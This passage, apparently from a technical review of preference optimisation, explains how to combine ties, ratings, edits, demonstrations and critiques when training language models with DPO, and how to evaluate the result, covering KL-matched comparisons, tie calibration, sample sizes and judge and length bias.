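| tie and ratings | 1.00 | 0.20 | no edit yet | 0.80 |
| tie, ratings and edit | 0.55 | 0.11 | 1.29 | 0.44 |

The ratings alone would give a margin of 1.21, and the tie reduces it to 0.80. The edit reduces it further, although the user never saw the slow plan. An edited version can beat the original because the edited version is very good or because the original isn't. The prior makes extreme rewards unlikely, so the estimate both raises r₃ and lowers r₁. Without a prior, r₃ could rise without limit and the edit would not change the margin.

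Whether an edit should count against the original depends on what else the user could have done. If the alternative was to use the original unchanged, the edit suggests that something was wrong with it. But users may delete hopeless answers and edit only those worth saving, in which case an edit is partly a sign that the answer was good. Jeon and colleagues suggest also modelling the user's decision to give one kind of feedback rather than another. For most product logs, this would require a record of deletions and unedited uses as well as edits.

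### What a wrong reliability does

The next table uses all three signals and changes one assumed reliability at a time.

| Assumed reliability | Margin r₁ − r₂ |
|---|---|
| 1 for everything | 0.44 |
| 10 for the comparison | 0.01 |
| 0.1 for the comparison | 0.65 |
| 10 for the ratings | 0.82 |
| 10 for the edit | 0.52 |

Overestimating the judge's reliability tenfold makes a tie override the ratings, because a very reliable judge would call a tie only if the two plans were almost exactly equal. The same error in the ratings or the edit has a smaller effect, because even a perfect rating only places a reward between two cutpoints, and a perfect edit only shows which version is better.

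Setting the judge's reliability ten times too low moves the margin by 0.21, about half as much as setting it ten times too high. This asymmetry holds more generally. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed reliability, b, rises. Suppose two responses differ by 1 in reward and someone picks the worse one. That choice gives odds of eᵇ to 1 against the correct order, which is 2.7 to 1 at b = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at b = 10. It would take ten correct verdicts at b = 1 to cancel one mistake at b = 10. If a person makes no mistakes, the true reward fits their choices as well as any other reward, however low the assumed b.

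Ghosal and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between coloured cells and the reward depends on the colours. They first estimated b from a simulated person's feedback on four rewards that the learner already knew, using five pieces of feedback for each. The learner then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. With very noisy feedback, the estimated b led to much better decisions than the usual b = 1, and did nearly as well as the true value. Estimating b also helped when the simulated person was short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, even though neither bias is random noise. It didn't help when the person was too optimistic about good outcomes.

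A study with seven real people showed the same pattern. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. The researchers used slippery controls to make the demonstrations hard, and estimating b improved the results for these. Estimating b made no difference for the comparisons because they were easy and people made few errors. The improvement was largest when the learner also used b to choose which kind of feedback to request next. The sample was small, and the slippery controls guaranteed that at least one kind of feedback would be unreliable.

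Reliability also affects which kind of feedback is worth collecting. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable but less informative when people were noisy, even with the same b for both. A noisy demonstrator can choose any of a huge number of uninformative options, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two options.

### Route one: turn everything into pairs

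DPO needs pairs, and the most direct way to get them is to convert each signal separately.

| Signal | Pair for DPO | What the conversion discards |
|---|---|---|
| ratings of 4 and 3 | first response beats second | the size of the gap and the absolute level |
| edit | edited version beats original | which change mattered most |
| demonstration | demonstration beats the model's own answer | how it compares with other possible answers |
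| written critique | a revised answer beats the original | any criticism the revision doesn't address |

In the example, the tie counts as half a vote for each plan, and the ratings count as one vote for the interval plan. The interval plan therefore has 1.5 of the 2 votes, so DPO's target is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. If the ratings had been 5 and 1, the target would still be 1.10, but the joint estimate from the tie and ratings would rise from 0.80 to 3.26.

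Edits convert well into comparisons because the two versions answer the same prompt and share much of their text. The text before the first change has the same probability in both versions, so it cancels from the reward margin, and training concentrates on the changed words and the text after them. The preference label is less certain, because a user may have made a change that improves the answer only for them, such as adding their own name or shortening a plan to fit on a card.

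A demonstration needs an opponent. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, paired demonstrations with random behaviour, which worked better in their control tasks than other weak opponents. In a language model, random text would be a poor opponent, since the model already knows to avoid it. A better one is the model's own answer to the same prompt, in line with the approach of Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a demonstration as the winner of a single choice against everything the agent has done. With K answers from the model, the loss is

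−log [ exp(r_demo) / ( exp(r_demo) + exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K) ) ].

In DPO, these rewards would be implicit rewards, and with K = 1 the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. LEOPARD can also use rankings among the demonstrations, as well as failed demonstrations, which it treats as worse than the agent's behaviour.

Pairing a demonstration as the preferred response with the model's answer as the rejected one assumes that the demonstration is always better. This assumption becomes less reliable as the model improves, and it may be false from the start for a running plan that a volunteer wrote in five minutes. A judge could compare a sample of demonstrations with the model's answers to estimate how often the assumption fails.

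Critiques are the hardest to convert. Jeon and colleagues would treat "too hard for a beginner" as a choice among all the things the critic could have written, where each remark stands for the responses that fit it, but this requires knowing which responses fit. A developer can instead ask a language model to revise the answer according to the critique, then label the revision as preferred. That label is partly imputed, because the person criticised the original but never saw the revision. If the model made the plan easier by removing the warm-up, training on the pair would favour plans without warm-ups, so a sample of these pairs needs human verdicts too.

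### Route two: fit one reward, then label pairs

The second route fits a reward model to all the feedback at once and uses it to label pairs for DPO. The joint loss is short:

```
# r(...) is the reward model's score; b_* are reliabilities
if comparison: loss = -logsigmoid(b_c * (r(winner) - r(loser)))
if tie:        loss = -(b_c * (r(y1) + r(y2)) / 2
                        - logsumexp(b_c * r(y1), b_c * r(y2),
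                                    b_c * (r(y1) + r(y2)) / 2))
if rating k:   loss = -log(sigmoid(b_r * (cut[k] - r(y)))
                           - sigmoid(b_r * (cut[k-1] - r(y))))
if edit:       loss = -logsigmoid(b_e * (r(edited) - r(original)))
if demo:       loss = -(b_d * r(demo)
                        - logsumexp(b_d * r(demo), b_d * r(samples)))
```

Here cut[0] is −∞ and the last cutpoint is +∞. In the worked example, the fitted margin of 0.44 gives the interval plan a fractional label of σ(0.44) = 0.61 against the slow plan. The model can also label a pair that nobody compared, such as the edited plan and the slow plan, where the edited plan's lead of 1.29 − 0.11 = 1.18 gives it a label of 0.76. The model can also use ratings of responses to different prompts, which can't form DPO pairs.

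This route discards the evidence behind each label. A label of 0.61 can come from three conflicting signals or from a hundred comparisons of which 61 favour the interval plan, and DPO treats both the same way. As with unlabelled pairs, the developer could train several reward models and give less weight to pairs on which they disagree. The labels also contain the reward model's systematic errors, which the developer can correct using human labels, as with any other judge model.

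Fitting a joint model requires enough feedback of each kind to estimate that kind's cutpoints and reliability. It is probably not worth doing with only 50 edits and 40 ratings. The joint model has a clear advantage when there are thousands of ratings spread over different prompts, because pairing would leave most of the data unused.

### When one judgment enters twice

Adding the log-likelihoods is valid only if the signals are independent given the reward. Signals from the same person at the same moment usually aren't. A user who edits a plan might leave three records of one opinion: a thumbs-down, a pair in which the edited version wins, and a finished text that a script saves as a demonstration.

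Suppose five people judge the two running plans. Three prefer the slow plan and two prefer the interval plan, so the target margin for the interval plan is log(2/3) = −0.41. One of the people who preferred the interval plan also gave ratings and wrote a critique, and a script turned each of these into another win for that plan. The interval plan now leads four wins to three because one person's preference was counted three times, and the target margin changes to log(4/3) = 0.29.

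Giving each of that person's three records a weight of 1/3 restores the original margin. This is right if the records are copies of one judgment. If the person rated the plans a week later without seeing their earlier verdict, the rating is partly new evidence, and a weight between 1/3 and 1 is appropriate. The developer needs an identifier that links records from the same person and session to apply these weights.

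Conversion alone can also count one judgment several times. If a developer pairs one demonstration with each of ten answers from the model, the ten DPO losses start with a combined pull of 10 × 0.5 = 5 on the demonstration. LEOPARD treats the demonstration as a single choice among the same eleven texts, which starts with a pull of 10/11 ≈ 0.91, and adding more answers never raises it above 1.

### Tests in control tasks

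Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback on ten tasks, most of which involved simulated walking robots, with some driving and a robot arm. The feedback consisted of ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (the average reward of a cluster of similar situations) and comparisons between such descriptions. Each dataset had 10,000 items. Descriptive feedback generally worked best, and in several tasks other kinds matched or beat ordinary comparisons. But the descriptions came from the true reward, and the researchers note that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

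Metz and colleagues combined the kinds of feedback by training a separate reward model on each and averaging the predictions. In the HalfCheetah task, the average matched the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Weighting each model by its confidence did not solve this. The simulation also left out any comparison in which the two returns differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the experiment can't show how well the combination would work with ties.

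MAVRL instead fits a single reward with the sum of log-likelihoods, and also estimates how uncertain each reward is. Baur and colleagues tested it on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals, which record when a supervisor would have interrupted the agent. The scores below are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets about 100. In the first two score columns, combining the four kinds also increases the total amount of feedback. In the last two, every method gets the same total, which is 256 items for LunarLander and 64 for the other tasks.

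| Task | Best single kind | All four kinds | Best single kind, equal total | All four kinds, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

The combination performs best on all three grids when it has more feedback in total. That advantage disappears when the total is equal, so much of it comes from having more data. On the trap grid, the combination is then clearly worse than comparisons alone. Part of the shortfall may be a failure of the search that chose how to split the equal total, since it could have put nearly everything into the best kind of feedback. On LunarLander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, and adding 768 other pieces of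 feedback to the same number of demonstrations lowered the score to 93.5.

The best evidence that different kinds of feedback complement each other comes from combining only demonstrations and ratings. With the same total amount of feedback, this mix scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse grid, well above any single kind. This makes sense because a demonstration shows one good path in detail, while ratings give a rough idea of everything else. On the trap grid, though, the mix scored only 55.5.

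Fitting one reward also did better than averaging separate reward models, which scored 54.9 on the cliff grid and 47.3 on the trap grid. Models trained separately can have different scales, and averaging then gives more weight to the model with the largest numbers.

The method's reliabilities act as weights between kinds of feedback, although Baur and colleagues describe it as free of manual weights. In the main experiments, the feedback came from nearly the same likelihoods that the method assumes, so they also tested making one kind of feedback far noisier than assumed. On the cliff grid, the combined score stayed at 90.3 with noisy comparisons and at 100 with noisy ratings or noisy stop signals. It fell to 38.1 with noisy demonstrations, about as low as when all four kinds were noisy (43.2).

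The grids used one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. Overestimating the reliability of the single demonstration was enough to undermine what the model learned from the other feedback. Each step of a demonstration counts as a separate choice, so one demonstration can have far more weight than its share of the items suggests.

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four control tasks, with 16 random seeds each. They compared it with two existing ways to use demonstrations and comparisons together, one of which learns from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. LEOPARD did better in all four tasks. Some of its advantage may come from using rankings among the demonstrations, which the other methods can't use. When the researchers varied the mix of feedback, demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons on one, and a full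 mix including failed demonstrations on one. They call these results "somewhat mixed and noisy".

### What carries over to language models

None of these experiments trained a language model. Metz and colleagues leave that to future work. Brown and colleagues suggest it, and note a broad lack of principled ways to train language models on feedback other than comparisons. The likelihoods carry over to language models because they need only a reward for each response, and the problems of wrong reliabilities and double counting carry over too. The ranking of feedback types probably doesn't. Demonstrations were unreliable in Ghosal and colleagues' user study because the controls were slippery, a difficulty that doesn't arise when a running coach writes a training plan.

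The best language-model evidence on mixed feedback comes from two studies, described earlier, that combined demonstrations with comparisons. In Lee and colleagues' tests of SSPO, nearly all of the gain came from adding imitation of dialogue responses to DPO. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on Reddit and news demonstrations before DPO improved the news summaries, but fine-tuning on Reddit demonstrations alone made them much worse.

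Demonstrations therefore had a large effect in both directions, as they did in the grid worlds. The factor of 20 between a demonstration's pull and a clear pair's would also suggest a large effect when the two losses are added, although Karouzos and colleagues ran the stages separately. Neither study included edits, ratings or critiques, so the case for adding those to DPO still rests on theory and control tasks.

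A developer can measure reliability without building a joint model. Ghosal and colleagues measured it by giving people a known reward. For text, a developer can give raters a stated goal, such as "prefer the plan with fewer sessions per week", and count how often they follow it. This measures how careful raters are, but it is a poor test of their judgment on open-ended questions. A more relevant check is to have raters compare a sample of the pairs converted from each kind of feedback, without telling them where the responses came from.

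Suppose the raters prefer the edited version in 85 of 100 edit pairs but agree with the order of only 65 of 100 pairs made from ratings. The developer can use these shares as fractional labels, which sets the target margin at log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for edits and log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 for ratings. Splitting the rating pairs by the size of the rating gap would recover some of the information lost in converting ratings to comparisons, since raters should agree with a 5 over a 1 more often than with a 4 over a 3.

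## Checking that the treatment worked

After a developer changes how the training data treat ties, missing labels or mixed feedback, a higher win rate isn't enough to show that the model improved. The change may also have altered the number of training pairs and the model's distance from the reference policy, and the evaluation has ties too.

The 54 human ties from the audit are too few to have a measurable effect. Suppose the developer has since collected 10,000 human comparisons on a form with a tie button, giving 8,000 clear pairs and 2,000 tied ones.

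### Baselines and budgets

| Method | Equal labelling cost | Equal number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8,000 clear | 8,000 clear |
| DPO with half-votes | 8,000 clear, 2,000 tied | 6,400 clear, 1,600 tied |
| New method, such as DPO-RK | 8,000 clear, 2,000 tied | 6,400 clear, 1,600 tied |

At equal labelling cost, every method starts from the same 10,000 judgments. This is the practical comparison, but methods that use ties get 25% more pairs and training steps than training on clear pairs alone. With equal numbers of pairs, each tie replaces a clear pair. If half-votes beat training on clear pairs alone at equal cost but lose with equal numbers of pairs, ties are worth keeping but a clear pair is worth more. If the new method beats training on clear pairs alone but does no better than half-votes, the gain comes from including the ties, and the new loss adds nothing.

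For imputed labels, the baselines are plain DPO on the human labels alone and plain DPO on the human and imputed labels together. The labelling cost should include calls to the judge and any human labels used to train or correct it.

The table contains five combinations of method and data. Training each combination at four values of β takes 20 runs. Repeating one run of each combination with two more random seeds takes another 10, and shows how much the results vary between training runs. Adding more test comparisons can't show this variation, because they only measure the models already trained.

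### Comparing models at equal KL divergence

Adding ties usually keeps the model closer to the reference policy, and so does raising β. If a tie method beats DPO at one value of β, DPO trained only on clear pairs might therefore have done equally well at another. Rafailov and colleagues dealt with the same problem when comparing DPO with reinforcement learning by training each method at several strengths of regularisation, measuring reward and KL divergence every 100 steps, and comparing the resulting curves.

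The summarisation results of Chen and colleagues show why this matters:

| Method | β | KL divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 0.5 | 5.8 | 59.0% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 0.3 | 10.0 | 63.7% |
| DPO-D | 0.5 | 9.9 | 67.2% |

DPO-D leads by 8.2 points at equal β, but by only 3.5 points (9 of the 256 test summaries) at equal KL divergence.

A low KL divergence does not by itself show that training worked. In the hyperparameter sweeps of *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), DPO sometimes had a lower KL divergence than its competitors because many of its runs had learned nothing beyond the starting model.

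### Held-out wins and ties

The held-out pairs should be a random sample of real comparisons, on prompts that don't appear in training. Ties and pairs with a clear winner need separate accuracy figures, because overall accuracy depends on the share of ties. If 20% of the pairs are ties, a model that never predicts a tie and picks the right winner in 75% of the other pairs scores 60% overall. If half are ties, the same model scores 37.5%.

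Accuracy also depends on the margin below which a pair counts as a tie. *Ties Matter* (2023), which evaluates automatic translation metrics, proposes tie calibration, which fits a separate threshold for each metric to labelled data. The scoring rule can change the conclusion. GEMBA-GPT-4 and MaTESe, which both produce many ties, ranked highest under one common correlation measure but no higher than fourth under accuracy with tie calibration.

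Chen and colleagues' Rao-Kupper rule instead uses a fixed threshold of |d| = 0.85, regardless of how large a model's margins usually are. This puts DPO trained on clear pairs at a disadvantage, because its margins are several times larger. A fairer test chooses a threshold for each model on half of the held-out prompts and measures accuracy on the other half.

The margins themselves are also informative. Their average on tied pairs is close to zero even for a bad model, because large positive and negative margins cancel, so the standard deviation is a better measure. Dividing it by the average margin on clear pairs allows for differences in scale. These are Chen and colleagues' results at β = 0.5:

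| Training | Average margin, clear pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 9.5 | 9.4 | 0.99 |
| DPO, forced winners | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.39 |
| DPO-RK | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| DPO-D | 4.8 | 2.3 | 0.48 |

Forcing winners on ties shrank the margins on clear pairs more than it shrank the spread on ties, so the ratio of the two got worse. But accuracy under the fixed rule rose from 52.8% to 57.5%. This may be because smaller margins fell below the threshold, without the model recognizing ties any better.

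*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that doesn't need ties labeled by people. It has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. The test also works for implicit rewards, since β · log Z(x) cancels when comparing answers to the same prompt. It measures a separate skill from ranking in general. The reward model with the highest overall score in the paper, 84.1, scored 81.2 on these prompts, while one with an overall score of 80.5 scored 90.6.

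### Calibration and imputed labels

A tie model predicts the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie. To check the tie probabilities, the developer sorts the held-out pairs into about ten groups by predicted tie probability and compares each group's average prediction with the share that people called tied. Win and loss predictions need the same check. If the model predicts 45% ties where people call 25% of pairs tied, ν is probably too high. If the observed share is the same in every group, the margins don't separate close pairs from clear ones, and changing ν won't help.

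This test also works for models trained without a tie loss. The developer fits ν and a scale factor for d on half of the held-out prompts, then checks the probabilities on the other half. Fitting ν also removes a limit in Chen and colleagues' settings, which cap every pair's tie probability at 0.5, even if 80% of judges would call the pair a tie.

If a judge model filled in missing training labels, agreement with those labels shows only that the policy learned to reproduce them. The developer also needs human labels for a random sample of the pairs the judge labeled. Suppose people label 200 of these pairs and disagree with the judge on 50. If the trained policy matches the human label on only 10 of those 50, it has mostly learned the judge's errors. A second sample, drawn from the same source but left out of training, shows whether the errors also appear on new pairs. If raters skipped some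 pairs, both samples have to include skipped pairs.

### One set of verdicts, three win rates

Suppose the new model meets the old one on 1,000 prompts, and wins 420, loses 380 and ties 200.

| Treatment of the 200 ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| dropped | 420/800 | 52.5% |
| half a win for each model | 520/1,000 | 52.0% |
| counted against the new model | 420/1,000 | 42.0% |

Under the same rule, the new model's win rate is 42.0% and the old model's is 38.0%, so the new model did not lose. Comparing 42.0% with 50% is meaningless.

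All three rules are in use. Lee drops ties, and *IRPM* (2026) gives them half credit when reporting a reward model's accuracy. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) counts a tie as a win for neither research agent, which matters little because only 4 of 168 pairs on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other are tied. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a mixed rule that discards verdicts that change with the order of the responses but keeps other ties in the denominator. If 120 of the 200 ties came from such order flips, that rule would give 420/880 = 47.7%. Publishing all the counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they want.

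Dropping ties and halving them lead to the same significance test. With W wins and L losses, the test statistic is approximately

z = (W − L) / √(W + L) = 40/√800 = 1.41,

which gives a p-value of 0.16, so these results don't show that either model is better. Half-votes bring the win rate closer to 50%, but they also reduce its standard error, from 1.8 points to 1.4.

Lee's appendix seems to show that half-votes need more data. There, they reduce the 10th-percentile margin across model pairs from 0.133 to 0.105 and raise the required number of judgments from 186 to 300. But the increase matches a formula for yes-or-no votes, which overstates the variance when many votes are halves. (The 0.133 also disagrees with the 0.082 in the paper's main results.)

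### How many comparisons are enough

To tell a true win rate of 52% from 50%, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.02²) = 4,900

decisive comparisons. If 20% of verdicts are ties, that takes about 6,100 comparisons in total. The 800 decisive verdicts in the example could reliably detect only a win rate of about 55%.

The judging method affects how many pairs are needed. The coarse judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tied 66.5% of pairs when it scored responses separately and 3.9% when it compared them directly. At those rates, 4,900 decisive verdicts would take about 14,600 pairs with separate scoring and 5,100 with direct comparison.

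Lee puts the usual number of judgments for a pair of models on Chatbot Arena at 500 or fewer. That is enough for most of the 34 well-sampled pairs in the study, since detecting their median margin of 0.32 with 90% power takes only 26 decisive judgments. But six of the pairs had margins of at most 0.10, and detecting the median margin of those six, 0.072, takes 506. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, 3 of 15 pairs were this close, and detecting their median margin of 0.037 takes 1,878. The exact shares of close pairs are uncertain because both samples are small. Two versions of one model that differ only in their treatment of ties will probably be among the close cases.

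Choosing prompts cleverly may not help. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the judgments does substantially better than sampling prompts in proportion to how common they are. A curated set can still help by making results more consistent across prompts. The variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Chatbot Arena as on the curated MT-Bench. However, a gain on curated prompts may not carry over to ordinary use.

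Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, then using it to calculate the full sample size. But a pilot this small gives only a very rough estimate. With 28 wins in 50, for example, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the required sample could be under 100 or unlimited. It is safer to decide in advance how large an improvement would be worth having.

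To claim that adding ties did no harm, the developer needs an equivalence test with bounds set beforehand, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), because a non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equal. If the bounds on the win rate are 48% and 52%, a standard test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between them. When the models are equal, about 5,400 decisive comparisons give an 80% chance of passing. The same paper also checks for errors in the evaluation itself by comparing two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero.

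These sample sizes assume independent verdicts. Verdicts on several answers to one prompt aren't independent, so the standard error should be clustered by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for this and for paired comparisons, which use the difference between two models on each prompt. In the summarisation example, the 3.5-point lead has a margin of error of about 8 points if the two sets of results are independent. Pairing would reduce it to about 5.5 points if the models' results differed on 20% of prompts.

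Testing many variants also makes some look better by chance. Five methods allow ten pairwise comparisons, so Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.005. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies this correction to every comparison and handles clustered errors and power calculations.

### When the judge or the length explains the gain

More judgments from one judge model don't remove its bias. Lee calculates that detecting a margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 independent judgments, but that no number is enough if all the judgments share a correlation of just 0.001. That correlation corresponds to a shared error of about 1.6 percentage points, which a judge model could easily have.

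The bias can favour the new method if the same judge filled in its training labels. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on data from models related to the judge, especially on subjective questions. Optimising one metric can cause a similar problem. In Chen and colleagues' Chinese–English experiment, the DPO run that collapsed had the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, but its score on COMET, another learned metric, fell from 77.9 to 70.2.

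Human labels can correct a judge's win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

corrected rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the judge's rate. Applied to decisive comparisons, q₁ is the share of the new model's real wins that the judge recognises, and q₀ is the share of its real losses. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a reported win rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate of (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%. Estimating q₀ and q₁ from 100 human-labelled pairs each leaves a margin of error of about nine points, however many verdicts the judge gives. The correction can therefore expose a false gain of 10 points but can't confirm a real gain of 2.

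Length is a common source of such bias. DPO made answers 10% to 40% longer in the experiments of *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), and many judges prefer longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that DPO raised the win rates of three Tülu 2 models by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points in the ordinary evaluation, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points when the comparison controlled for length. Most of the gain remained, but length accounted for 1.3 to 1.5 points, which is close to the 2-point improvement that takes 4,900 comparisons to detect. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives a version of DPO with a length penalty, which can be used if length remains a problem.

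### Symptoms and next tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Margins collapse on all pairs | forced winners on ties; unlabelled pairs or real wins entered as ties | compare the spread on ties with the average clear margin; send a sample of the ties to new raters |
| Large margins on tied pairs | no ties in training; memorised coin flips; some "ties" hide a preference | compare training ties with held-out ties; get new verdicts on those with the largest margins |
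| Gain vanishes under another judge | the first judge also labelled the training data; the model exploits that judge's bias | get human verdicts on a random sample, and estimate each judge's error rates |
| Answers grow longer | winners in the training data are longer; the judge rewards length | compare answers of similar length; check whether margins on ties rise with the difference in length |
| Gain vanishes at equal KL divergence | ties only added regularisation | retune β for DPO on clear pairs |
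| Low KL divergence and no gain | β too high; too many ties; failed training | lower β; check accuracy on the clear training pairs |
| Policy repeats the judge's errors on imputed pairs | systematic bias in the imputed labels | label a random sample by hand and retrain with the judge correction |
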